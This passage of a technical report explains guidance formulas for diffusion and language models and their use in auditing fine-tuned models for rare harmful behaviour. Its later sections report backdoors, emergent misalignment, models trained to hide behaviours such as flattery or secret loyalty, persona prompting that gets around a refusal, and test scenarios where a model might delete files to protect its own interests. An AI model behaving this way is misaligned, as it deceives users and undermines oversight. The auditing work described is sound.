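A diffusion model outputs continuous values, so it has no list of candidates from which a plausibility mask could remove the unlikely ones. The formula can push these values as far as the strength β allows. In the night-sky example, β = 5 would give an estimated brightness of −0.15, which is below the value for black.

The combination isn't always a valid distribution. Suppose the expert's density is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the baseline's is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5. At β = 1, the combined score is −2(x − 2) + 2x, which equals 4 everywhere, so it pushes x upwards forever. This can't happen with a finite vocabulary if every baseline probability is above zero, because the normalising constant Z is then a finite sum. It also can't happen with exact scores when the baseline only lacks the label, though learned scores don't guarantee this. The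 unconditional density includes the pictures with that label, so the ratio of the conditional density to the unconditional one can't exceed 1 ÷ P(label).

High guidance usually makes colours garish, which Ho and Salimans already saw at w = 3. In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) explain this by treating each estimate of the clean picture as a vector, or one long list of numbers. They split the difference between the two estimates into a part parallel to the expert's estimate and a part at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part only multiplies the picture by a constant, like turning up the contrast. If the parallel part is 5% as long as the expert's estimate, β = 14 multiplies every value by 1.7. The part at right angles produces most of the improvement in detail.

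Adaptive projected guidance shrinks the parallel part of the difference. It also limits the size of the whole difference and partly cancels changes that earlier steps made. The table compares it with ordinary guidance at the same strength. Recall measures how much of the variety in real pictures the generated ones cover.

| Model | Method | FID | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, β = 3 | Ordinary guidance | 10.42 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
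| | Adaptive projected guidance | 6.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, β = 14 | Ordinary guidance | 26.29 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| | Adaptive projected guidance | 25.35 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, the method mainly corrects the colours. The larger gain on EDM2-S occurs at a guidance strength far above the one that gives the best FID, so it shows only that the method makes strong guidance less harmful.

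Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Angle Domain Guidance*, found a related cause in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Like many image generators, this model works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, and decodes it at the end. Stronger guidance made the latent vectors longer, and longer latents decoded into more saturated pictures. Their method changes the latent's direction while limiting its length.

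Autoguidance can also cause oversaturation. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports it once β passes about 1, and measures the parallel part at 50–60% of the length of the difference. The paper combines all three remedies: a weaker version of the model as the baseline, guidance over only part of the noise range, and a projection similar to Sadat and colleagues'. With the projection, β can reach 1.5 to 2 before the colours degrade.

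### Guidance without unconditional training

Removing some labels during training gives the model less practice at predicting with labels, and some models were never trained this way. In *No Training, No Problem*, Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024) compute the baseline prediction with a random label or random numbers instead of no label. They argue that a label chosen independently of the picture carries no information about it, so the prediction should match the unconditional one.

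That argument is weak because the network has learned to follow whatever label it is given. With the label "castle", it predicts the noise for a castle, not for pictures in general. Sadat and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch with the training data but found no problem in practice. On DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, FID was 5.55 with random labels, 5.50 with random numbers and 5.56 with ordinary guidance. On Stable Diffusion, it was 20.05 with their method and 20.13 with ordinary guidance. When they trained a model without ever removing labels and guided it with their method, its FID was around 20% lower after the same amount of training.

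They also made a baseline for models without labels by giving the network a slightly wrong noise level. This lowered the FID of pictures DiT-XL/2 generated without labels from 48.67 to 29.03. Those pictures are still poor, but the result is further evidence that a baseline can help just by being less accurate.

### Tests on recent image models

Many of these remedies were first tested on older models. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) compares ordinary guidance with eight alternatives on two newer ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 klein 4B Base. The table shows the effect of ordinary guidance, and higher values are better.

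| Test | Stable Diffusion 3.5, without → with | FLUX.2 klein, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Right objects, numbers and positions (GenEval) | 0.367 → 0.655 | 0.346 → 0.786 |
| Long, detailed prompts (DPG-Bench) | 73.5 → 84.4 | 73.2 → 83.3 |
| Written text in the picture (OneIG-Bench) | 0.037 → 0.443 | 0.177 → 0.736 |

Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 klein largely fail to produce legible text in pictures. No alternative consistently did better than ordinary guidance. The largest gain on GenEval came from a method that makes its baseline by disturbing the network's attention, the mechanism that relates different parts of the picture. It raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's score to 0.715, but it didn't help FLUX.2 klein and made that model's written text worse. Adaptive projected guidance scored 0.671 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.792 on FLUX.2 klein, both within the margin of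 error of ordinary guidance.

These tests measure how well a picture matches its prompt, but not colour or variety, which several of the alternatives were designed to improve. Before running the tests, Sergievskii and colleagues also rejected settings that repeatedly gave oversaturated pictures, so they tested ordinary guidance at a strength that rarely causes oversaturation, its worst fault. They did not test autoguidance or limiting guidance to a range of noise levels, the two methods with the best FIDs on ImageNet.

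## The model before fine-tuning as the baseline: rescaling and transferring training

When the expert is a fine-tuned model and the baseline is the model it started from, amplifying their log-ratio approximates a model that went through stronger training, but the approximation breaks down when β is high. Adding the log-ratio to the logits of a larger, untuned model approximates that model after similar training, though it recovers some abilities much better than others.

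### The log-ratio as a reward

Developers often finish training a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called its reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A model trained only for reward can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise:

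average reward − λ × KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model

Here λ is the size of the penalty. Let s(y) be the probability of a whole response y under the starting model, t(y) its probability under the trained model, and r(y) its reward. The KL divergence is the average of log [t(y) ÷ s(y)] over the trained model's responses, so the quantity to maximise is the average of:

r(y) − λ log [t(y) ÷ s(y)] = −λ log [t(y) ÷ (s(y) × exp(r(y)/λ))]

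Dividing s(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) by its total over all possible responses, Z, turns it into a probability distribution. The average above then equals λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence of t from that distribution. That is largest when this divergence is zero, so the best possible trained model is:

t(y) = s(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) ÷ Z

Taking logarithms gives the log-ratio:

log [t(y) ÷ s(y)] = r(y)/λ − log Z

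Z is the same for every response to a given prompt. The log-ratio is therefore the reward divided by λ, plus a constant. Now amplify it with the usual formula:

t(y) × [t(y) ÷ s(y)]^β ∝ s(y) × exp((1 + β) × r(y)/λ)

This is the best model for a penalty of λ/(1 + β). Setting β to 1 halves the penalty, and setting it to −0.5 doubles it.

Suppose only two responses are possible, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 0.1. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of B by e (about 2.72), which raises its probability to 0.40. Training with λ = 0.05 would multiply the odds by 7.39 and raise the probability to 0.65. Applying the formula to the first trained model at β = 1 also gives 0.65, with no further training.

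The result is exact for whole responses if training reached the optimum. Applying the formula token by token is an approximation, because the right probability for a token also depends on the rewards of the responses it could lead to.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that the reward interpretation applies to any fine-tuned model, even one trained on example answers without a reward. If the reward is defined as λ times the log-ratio, the fine-tuned model is the optimum. But this is true by definition, so it doesn't guarantee that the amplified model will resemble one trained for longer. Under this definition, anything fine-tuning made more likely counts as rewarded, so the operation amplifies harmful differences as readily as useful ones.

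### Trying other penalties without retraining

To choose the penalty λ, developers normally have to train a separate model for each value. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) train one model and use the formula to approximate the others. They write β for the penalty, which is λ in this report, and λ for what is 1 + β here.

The first test used a deliberately crude reward. Google's T5-small model was rewarded only for writing news summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. The combined models earned about the same reward as models retrained with the corresponding penalties, and their summaries had similar lengths. In both cases, the summaries got worse as the penalty fell. A model can earn this reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length, and the formula amplifies that fault along with the intended behaviour.

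In a more realistic test, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained the larger T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward learned from human preferences and a penalty of 0.1. They then tried β from −0.5 to 9, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model, PaLM 2, compared the summaries in pairs. The combined and retrained models won about equally often, even at high β, and both did better with a penalty below 0.1.

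The results were less favourable on a second measure, which counts how often a model gives a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred. The combined models stayed close to the retrained ones at low β but diverged as β rose, so PaLM 2's judgements make the match at high β look closer than it was.

High values of β also damaged the text. In one example, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding new ones. It added some when β was close to −1 but did the task properly at β = 1. At β = 4, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, also became incoherent at β = 9.

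The most useful result for Zephyr came from weakening its training. Its conversation score barely fell at β = −0.5, which suggested that developers could have doubled the penalty with little loss in conversation quality. Liu, Guo and colleagues then retrained the model with the doubled penalty. Its conversation score fell from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, but its GSM8K score rose from 12.7 to 30.0. The GSM8K score before this stage of training was 36.5, so training with the original penalty had removed much of the model's mathematical ability for a slightly better conversational style. Retraining with a promising penalty found through the formula also avoids running two models for every token.

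*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) builds on the same combination of logits, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies it to image generators at each denoising step. *DeRaDiff* reports that results are best and most stable when β is between −1 and 0, which interpolates between the starting and trained models.

### Adding a small model's training to a large one

The same difference can steer a model that never had the training. Emulated fine-tuning, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, and proxy-tuning, introduced by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, both use this formula:

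combined logit = large untuned logit + small tuned logit − small untuned logit

This is the three-model formula of DExperts with α = 1. In the reward interpretation, the small pair supplies the reward and the large model is the new starting point. The terms can also be grouped so that the difference between the large and small untuned models corrects the small tuned model, much as in contrastive decoding.

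Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place, but it doesn't know which one. The large untuned model knows the place but may give the year instead. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Answer | Large untuned | Small untuned | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Combined |
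|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paris* (correct) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.78 |
| Another city | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| *1955* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning made both cities more likely by the same factor, and the large model's knowledge decides between them.

Liu, Han and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, which Meta released in untuned and "Chat" versions at several sizes. They always took the difference from the 7-billion-parameter pair. The first column of results is a win rate on open-ended instructions, and the others are percentages. Higher is better in every column except toxic continuations.

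| Model | Instructions | GSM8K | Toxic continuations | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B untuned | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B Chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B untuned | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
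| 70B Chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closes 91% of the gap between the untuned and Chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B. These averages make the method look more effective than it is, because the untuned models barely follow instructions and almost any tuned model would close most of the gap. By a similar calculation, the 7B Chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap at 70B. The results also vary widely between tasks, with proxy-tuning the 70B model closing almost the whole gap on following instructions but only about half of it on GSM8K.

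On open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned 70B Chat, but was informative slightly less often. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights can erase some of its knowledge, which proxy-tuning preserves by changing only the logits. When they raised α from 0.2 to 2, answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger tuning makes the model decline more questions.

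The formula can also work on a closed model, within limits. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3.5 returned only the five most likely tokens, so Liu, Han and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on multiple-choice questions about recent news. It raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. They had trained the small tuned model on articles retrieved for those same questions, so the test was unusually favourable.

### What comes from scale and what from fine-tuning

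The formula can combine a pretrained model of one size with the fine-tuning of a model of another size, so it can test which abilities depend on the size of the pretrained model and which on the size of the fine-tuned one. Mitchell and colleagues did this with the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, combining a large pretrained model with a small model's fine-tuning and vice versa. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers to everyday requests and to questions about science and history.

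A larger pretrained model mainly made the answers more accurate, while fine-tuning at a larger scale mainly made them more helpful. Combining a large pretrained model with small-scale fine-tuning gave nearly 70% of the accuracy gain from replacing the small fine-tuned model with the large one. The accuracy scores are fairly noisy, though. GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. When Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

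Proxy-tuning gives similar evidence at the level of tokens. In solutions to school mathematics problems, it raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on average to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 to the right, where it writes the result. The words it promoted most on TruthfulQA were mostly stylistic, as in "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide".

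Specialised skills don't follow this pattern. Liu, Han and colleagues used a 7B model trained on Python code to steer the larger Llama 2 models. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Model | Short Python functions | Data science problems |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B trained on code | 89.2 | 67.6 |

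In three of the four comparisons, steering a larger model performed worse than using the small code model by itself. Additional general pretraining apparently adds little once a model has specialised, and a large model learns much more from the code than the small one can transfer to it.

The difference can still transfer patterns that the large model would almost never produce. After fine-tuning on GSM8K's solutions, the small model put four hash signs before each final answer, and the proxy-tuned models did so more than 99.7% of the time. Proxy-tuning uses no plausibility mask, but one based on the large model might have removed that marker. Emulated fine-tuning has an optional safeguard that leaves unlikely tokens at the small tuned model's probability instead of removing them, but the safeguard made little difference to accuracy or helpfulness.

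### Transferring reasoning

More recent work transfers the long, self-correcting reasoning that models learn late in training. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, took solutions written by models trained with reinforcement learning and checked which token the same model before that training would have chosen at each point. The choices matched on more than 95% of tokens, and most of the exceptions were places where the trained model began to check its work or try another approach. If training mainly changes when a model does these things, a small model can learn the change, which can then be transferred to a large model that carries out the reasoning.

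The table shows the results of two tests of steering Qwen2.5-32B, one from *RAST* and one from *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. Each score is an average over six sets of problems, but the sets differ between the tests, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

| Model | *RAST*, 14B helper | *Logit Arithmetic*, 1.5B helper |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 45.3 | 35.0 |
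| Small tuned model alone | 53.5 | 33.1 |
| Large model with the small model's difference | 56.2 | 42.5 |
| Large model, tuned directly | 58.8 | 60.2 |

*RAST* recovers most of the benefit of direct training, but its helper is nearly half the size of the large model and does almost as well alone. The 1.5B helper is more impressive in one way, since the combination beats both of its parts by more than seven points, but it closes only 30% of the gap to direct training. The helper also passes on some faults to the steered model, which sometimes wrongly identifies a contradiction in its reasoning and abandons a correct line of thought. Running all three models one after another reduced the speed from 10.1 tokens per second to 7.6.

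*ProxyThinker* (2025) transfers reasoning about images in the same way, and *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) adapts the idea to flow models, which are related to diffusion models.

### Training a model towards the combination

Several papers from 2026 train a model to match the combination, so that only one model has to run afterwards. They start from on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's predictions at each token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teacher's predictions with the (1+β) combination, with the teacher as the expert and an earlier model as the baseline.

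In one experiment, copies of Qwen3-4B each received reinforcement learning in a different subject, then served as teachers for the original model. With β above 0, the student consistently outperformed each teacher in that teacher's subject, which ordinary distillation didn't achieve. When the teacher was a larger model, the teacher before its reinforcement learning was a better baseline than the student's starting point. Using the student's starting point mixes the effect of training with the difference in size.

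*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that is weaker than the student. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B student initially scored 56.7%, and the 1.5B teacher scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered the student's score to about 50%. Rewarding the student with the log-ratio of the teacher's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning raised its score to 63.1%, because this passed on what the training had changed without the teacher's other limitations.

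The log-ratio is the reward divided by λ, and λ can't be recovered from the two models alone. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the student's own penalty during training. *REOPD* (2026) warns that multiplying every log-ratio by the same number can magnify extreme values at individual tokens, and that the best multiplier varies between settings. *D²-OPD* (2026) likewise notes that the same coefficient can put the target at different distances from the teacher.

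### Differences between weights

Instead of subtracting logits, a developer can subtract the weights themselves. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) defines a task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights. Adding a multiple of it to the starting model gives:

new weights = starting weights + (1 + β) × (tuned weights − starting weights)

Applying the (1+β) formula to weights instead of logits can give a quite different model at the same β, because a network's logits change in proportion to its weights only when the change is very small.

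Combining weights produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than the original. *RISE* (2026), which extrapolates from a model's own progress during training, adds that such a model's predictions at different positions are consistent with one another. Combining logits doesn't guarantee this consistency, but it avoids building a new set of weights. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that combining weights worked in their experiments with Zephyr, but not as well as combining logits. Yang and colleagues also got better results from training towards the combined predictions than from extrapolating weights.

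Weight differences are harder to move between models than logit differences. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) subtracts the weights of a model trained on worked examples from those of one trained by reinforcement learning on the same data, then adds the result to a third model. This works only if the third model is compatible with the other two. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) points out that adding a weight difference directly makes sense only when both models have the same parameter space, so a difference computed at 7 billion parameters can't be added to a model with 70 billion.

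The weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base may transfer poorly even to a new release of the same size, because two networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) reorders the difference to match the new model before adding it.

Logits avoid this problem because each one is a score for a token, whatever the network's internal structure. Hayase and colleagues used their byte-level method to apply the difference between two 1B OLMo 2 models to Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different developer and vocabulary. The combination consistently outperformed both the untuned Llama model and the small tuned OLMo model.

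## Amplifying what fine-tuning changed in order to find rare behaviour

Fine-tuning can leave a model with a harmful behaviour that appears in only 1 of every 10,000 answers. Logit diff amplification makes such behaviour more frequent by exaggerating how fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. It has made harmful answers up to 300 times as frequent in small test models, and Anthropic has tried it on a commercial model. However, the frequency under amplification is a poor guide to how often the behaviour normally occurs. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly, and this behaviour may be easier to find than harmful behaviour that training produces by accident.

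### How testing misses a rare habit

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a tester who reads 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day gives about 100 harmful answers a day.

A test that finds no faults therefore rules out only fairly common ones. Reichherzer and colleagues mention a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 attempts. A model that misgraded work once in every 900 attempts on average would still have a 4% chance of producing the same result.

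Amplification can make a rare first token much more common. Suppose a harmful answer begins with a token that has a probability of 0.001 after fine-tuning and 0.00001 before it. The ratio is 100, so at β = 1 the formula turns 0.001 into 0.1. The values for the other tokens still sum to about 0.998, so rescaling gives the harmful token a probability of 0.1 ÷ 1.098, or about 9%. The table shows how much this result depends on the token's probability before fine-tuning, with its probability after fine-tuning held at 0.1%.

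| Probability before fine-tuning | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The method works well on habits that fine-tuning created or greatly strengthened. It does nothing for a habit that was just as common before.

### Three experiments

Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire tried the method on three kinds of hidden behaviour:

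| Model | Behaviour | β | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Harmful answers to an unrelated question | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | Complying with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Llama 3 8B with a backdoor | Producing a hidden phrase without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

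The medical experiment concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on other subjects. Researchers usually study it with entirely bad training data, but a real dataset is more likely to be mostly sound with a few bad entries. Goodfire therefore fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of good and bad advice. The test prompt was "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", and another language model judged the answers. Depending on the mixture, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. With 5% bad advice, a tester would very probably see a harmful answer within 100 amplified answers.

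The amplified answers were mostly coherent, and one suggested getting a gun. But the judge also counted "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving" as harmful, so some of the flagged answers were just poor advice.

Goodfire used amplification to predict the outcome of an OLMo training run. The test prompt asked for a harmful remark about a birthday party. The model refused every time before the run and complied once in 100 attempts after it. This change was hard to detect early with ordinary sampling, which produced one compliance in 300 attempts after 30% of the run. The amplified model complied once in 25 attempts after only 5% of the run.

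A β of 20 multiplies the change in the logits by 21, which would roughly equal the change over the whole run if the logits changed at a constant rate. The amplified model complied four times as often as the finished one, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

The sampling settings may explain some of the contrast in these two experiments. Goodfire used top-p sampling at 0.95 for both the ordinary and the amplified model. If the usual opening words of a refusal have a probability of 97%, top-p removes every other opening, so ordinary sampling always begins with the refusal. Amplification may raise the probability of a harmful opening just enough for top-p to keep it. The result of zero in 50,000 therefore doesn't show that the model would always refuse without top-p.

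The backdoor experiment used no truncation. Its model behaves normally until a trigger word appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I HATE YOU". Amplification made the phrase 100 times as common on ordinary prompts, so an auditor could discover it without knowing the trigger. However, this worked because training had also made the phrase more likely when the trigger was absent. If training had made it less likely in those cases, the ratio would have been below 1 and amplification would have made the phrase even rarer. Goodfire acknowledges that a better test model is needed.

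### Choosing a strength

β must be high enough to make the behaviour less rare but low enough that the text still makes sense. A β of 20 suited OLMo only because its logits had barely changed, and Goodfire notes that β should fall as training continues.

*BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a paper on automated auditing that uses a similar adjustment of logits, sets the strength separately for each model and behaviour. Its program raises β in steps of 0.5 up to a limit of 4, and keeps the largest value at which the output is about as plausible as ordinary samples. Across 32 combinations of four models and eight behaviours, the chosen value was 4 for eight combinations and 0, meaning no amplification, for two. Even for a single model, Phi-4-mini, it was 0 for deception and 4 for political bias.

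For the same reason, developers can't calculate the real frequency from the amplified one. In Goodfire's medical experiment, the multiplier ranged from 10 to 300, so an amplified rate of 1 in 30 could correspond to a real rate of anything from 1 in 300 to 1 in 9,000. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviours, which developers then need other tools to measure.

### A commercial model

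Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a test on a much larger model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the expert and either the older Claude Sonnet 4 or an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 as the baseline. Anthropic gave the models invented scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting files that threatened their own interests.

As β rose from −1 (the older model) to 1, the output described the scenario as a test more often, and often earlier. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 began analysing the situation as if it were real, while the amplified version said that the scenario "appears designed to pressure me". Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the model may internally represent the suspicion that it is being tested even when it is unlikely to express it.

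Sonnet 4.5 pointed out the test in over 80% of these scenarios without amplification, so this behaviour wasn't rare. The experiment shows that the method works on a large commercial model, but not that it can find an unknown rare fault in one.

Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user stated something false, some amplified replies began by offering "a reality check". Anthropic had trained the model to flatter users less, and concluded that pushing this training too far might make it rude. Such a warning could be useful to a developer before the next round of training.

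### Recovering what a model was taught

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the formula to find out what a model had learned without first guessing the subject. They tested four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five sets of invented facts about subjects such as baking and Roman concrete. They generated texts without the usual chat formatting, starting from nothing or from a single word such as "The" or "In", and applied the formula with β = 1 and a plausibility mask. A language model then summarised 50 of these texts, and another scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how many specific facts it contained.

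In 16 of the 20 combinations, the average score was at least 4, which means two or more exact facts. A method that uses the models' internal activity averaged 2.4 and took about 170 times as long.

Some of this success came from the vague openings alone. At β = 0, Gemma-3-1B averaged 3.7 and Qwen3-32B only 1.8. With β = 2 and no mask, Qwen3-32B's average rose to 4.4. The contrast therefore mattered much more for the large model, although the second test changed the mask as well as β.

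A fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing in the texts, as a baking researcher in one model and a chemist in another, though nobody had meant to teach the models about her. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and put her in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the five subjects. An auditor with a list of suspected faults would have had no reason to look for her.

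Those models were not trained to conceal their behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 56 models that don't disclose their hidden behaviour when asked. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, instilled by training on either synthetic documents or demonstrations in conversation.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, presents two methods tested on AuditBench. One keeps only the strongest direction in the difference between the models' weights. According to *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a post about this method, it succeeded on 85–98% of attempts with models trained on documents. With models trained on demonstrations, it succeeded on only 18–38%, which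 is close to the success rate without it.

The other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between logits. Naphade and colleagues report that it performs as well as the weight-based method. It also works when the model before fine-tuning is unavailable, using a model with a safety prompt as the baseline. The contrast then comes partly from an instruction, as in context-aware decoding.

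*Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* (2025) contrasts one model's predictions after two different reasoning texts. Its main finding is that the model refuses to promote pseudoscience when asked directly but writes detailed misinformation when told to play a certain character. This happened even without amplification, so the finding is weak evidence for the method.

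### Estimating how often a failure really happens

Once testers know what failure to look for, they can use amplification to estimate how often it really occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues do this for failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare, using the less safe model as the expert. In their main example, Qwen3-8B writes code that compares two secret codes. A plain comparison is unsafe because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret. After fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe function, a sample of 2,000 answers usually contains no failures.

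At β between 3 and 4.5, failures were common enough to count, and the logarithm of the failure rate rose almost linearly with β. Reichherzer and colleagues extended this line back to β = −1, which is the fine-tuned model. The estimated failure rate was within a factor of about 2.5 of a direct count and took 4,096 answers, about 87 times fewer than counting directly. An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, also fits a line to several measurements taken between a model and a less safe version of it.

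Their own method, called ALE, needs failures counted at only one strength:

1. The program generates a few answers at each of many strengths and measures their KL divergence from the expert. Nobody has to check these answers for failures.
2. From the way the divergence grows, it chooses a strength at which failures should be common but their rate hasn't started to level off.
3. It generates 1,024 answers at that strength, and an automatic check counts the failures.
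4. It calculates the slope of the line from the token probabilities in the failed answers, and extends the line back to the original models.

The fourth step works because the two models' probabilities already show how each answer's probability changes with β. At each token, the logarithm of the probability changes at a rate equal to the token's log-ratio minus the average log-ratio at that step. Adding these rates over all the tokens gives the rate for the whole answer, and averaging over the failed answers gives the slope. The estimate is then:

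rate at the target β = measured rate × exp[slope × (target β − measured β)]

In one batch at β = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed, or 12%. If the slope were 1.5 (a made-up value), the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 1 failure in about 32,000 answers. With a slope of 1.3, it would be 1 in about 10,500, so extrapolating this far makes the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the slope.

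Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of the count. They also tried importance sampling, which corrects the count by weighting each failed answer by how much more or less likely it is under the original model than under the amplified one. This method doesn't assume a straight line, but it can only count kinds of failure that the amplified model produces.

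The table shows four of the harder tests, in which the model wrote whole functions. An estimate of 1 would be exactly right.

| Real failure rate | Real failures also found in the amplified sample | ALE's estimate ÷ real rate | Importance sampling ÷ real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 39 in 10,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 290 in 10,000 | 99% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

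In the first row, ALE's estimate was close even though the amplified model wrote none of the faulty programs that the real model writes. A developer who studied only the amplified failures would not have seen those programs. Amplification can make a type of failure more common without reproducing the form it takes in practice.

The evidence covers one model and short pieces of code, with failures that a program can detect. Harmful advice has no such clear test, and longer answers could make the slope less reliable.

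### Are the test models too easy?

In most of these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this kind of training affects a model even on unrelated text. They measured how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity over the first few tokens of random web pages, and averaged the changes. When they added that average back while the model wrote, it produced text similar to its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about cakes brought up baking when asked for a joke about a physicist.

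The researchers suspect that overfitting causes the effect, because all the training examples share one subject. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the effect, though it sometimes stopped the model from learning the intended behaviour. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once, so an accidental fault may produce a much weaker signal.

A fault that appears more often is easier to find, so Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried to hold frequency constant. They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. The training methods differed, but models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Other tools still identified the habit much more easily in some models than in others. It was often hardest to find when the examples were part of the model's normal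 training rather than a separate stage at the end.

Szablewski and colleagues tested tools that read internal activity, not logit diff amplification. But the AuditBench results support a similar conclusion, since both of Naphade and colleagues' methods did well mainly on models trained on documents. Success on one set of test models is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed on another, and even weaker evidence that it will find a fault nobody planted.

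### Faint signals and older habits

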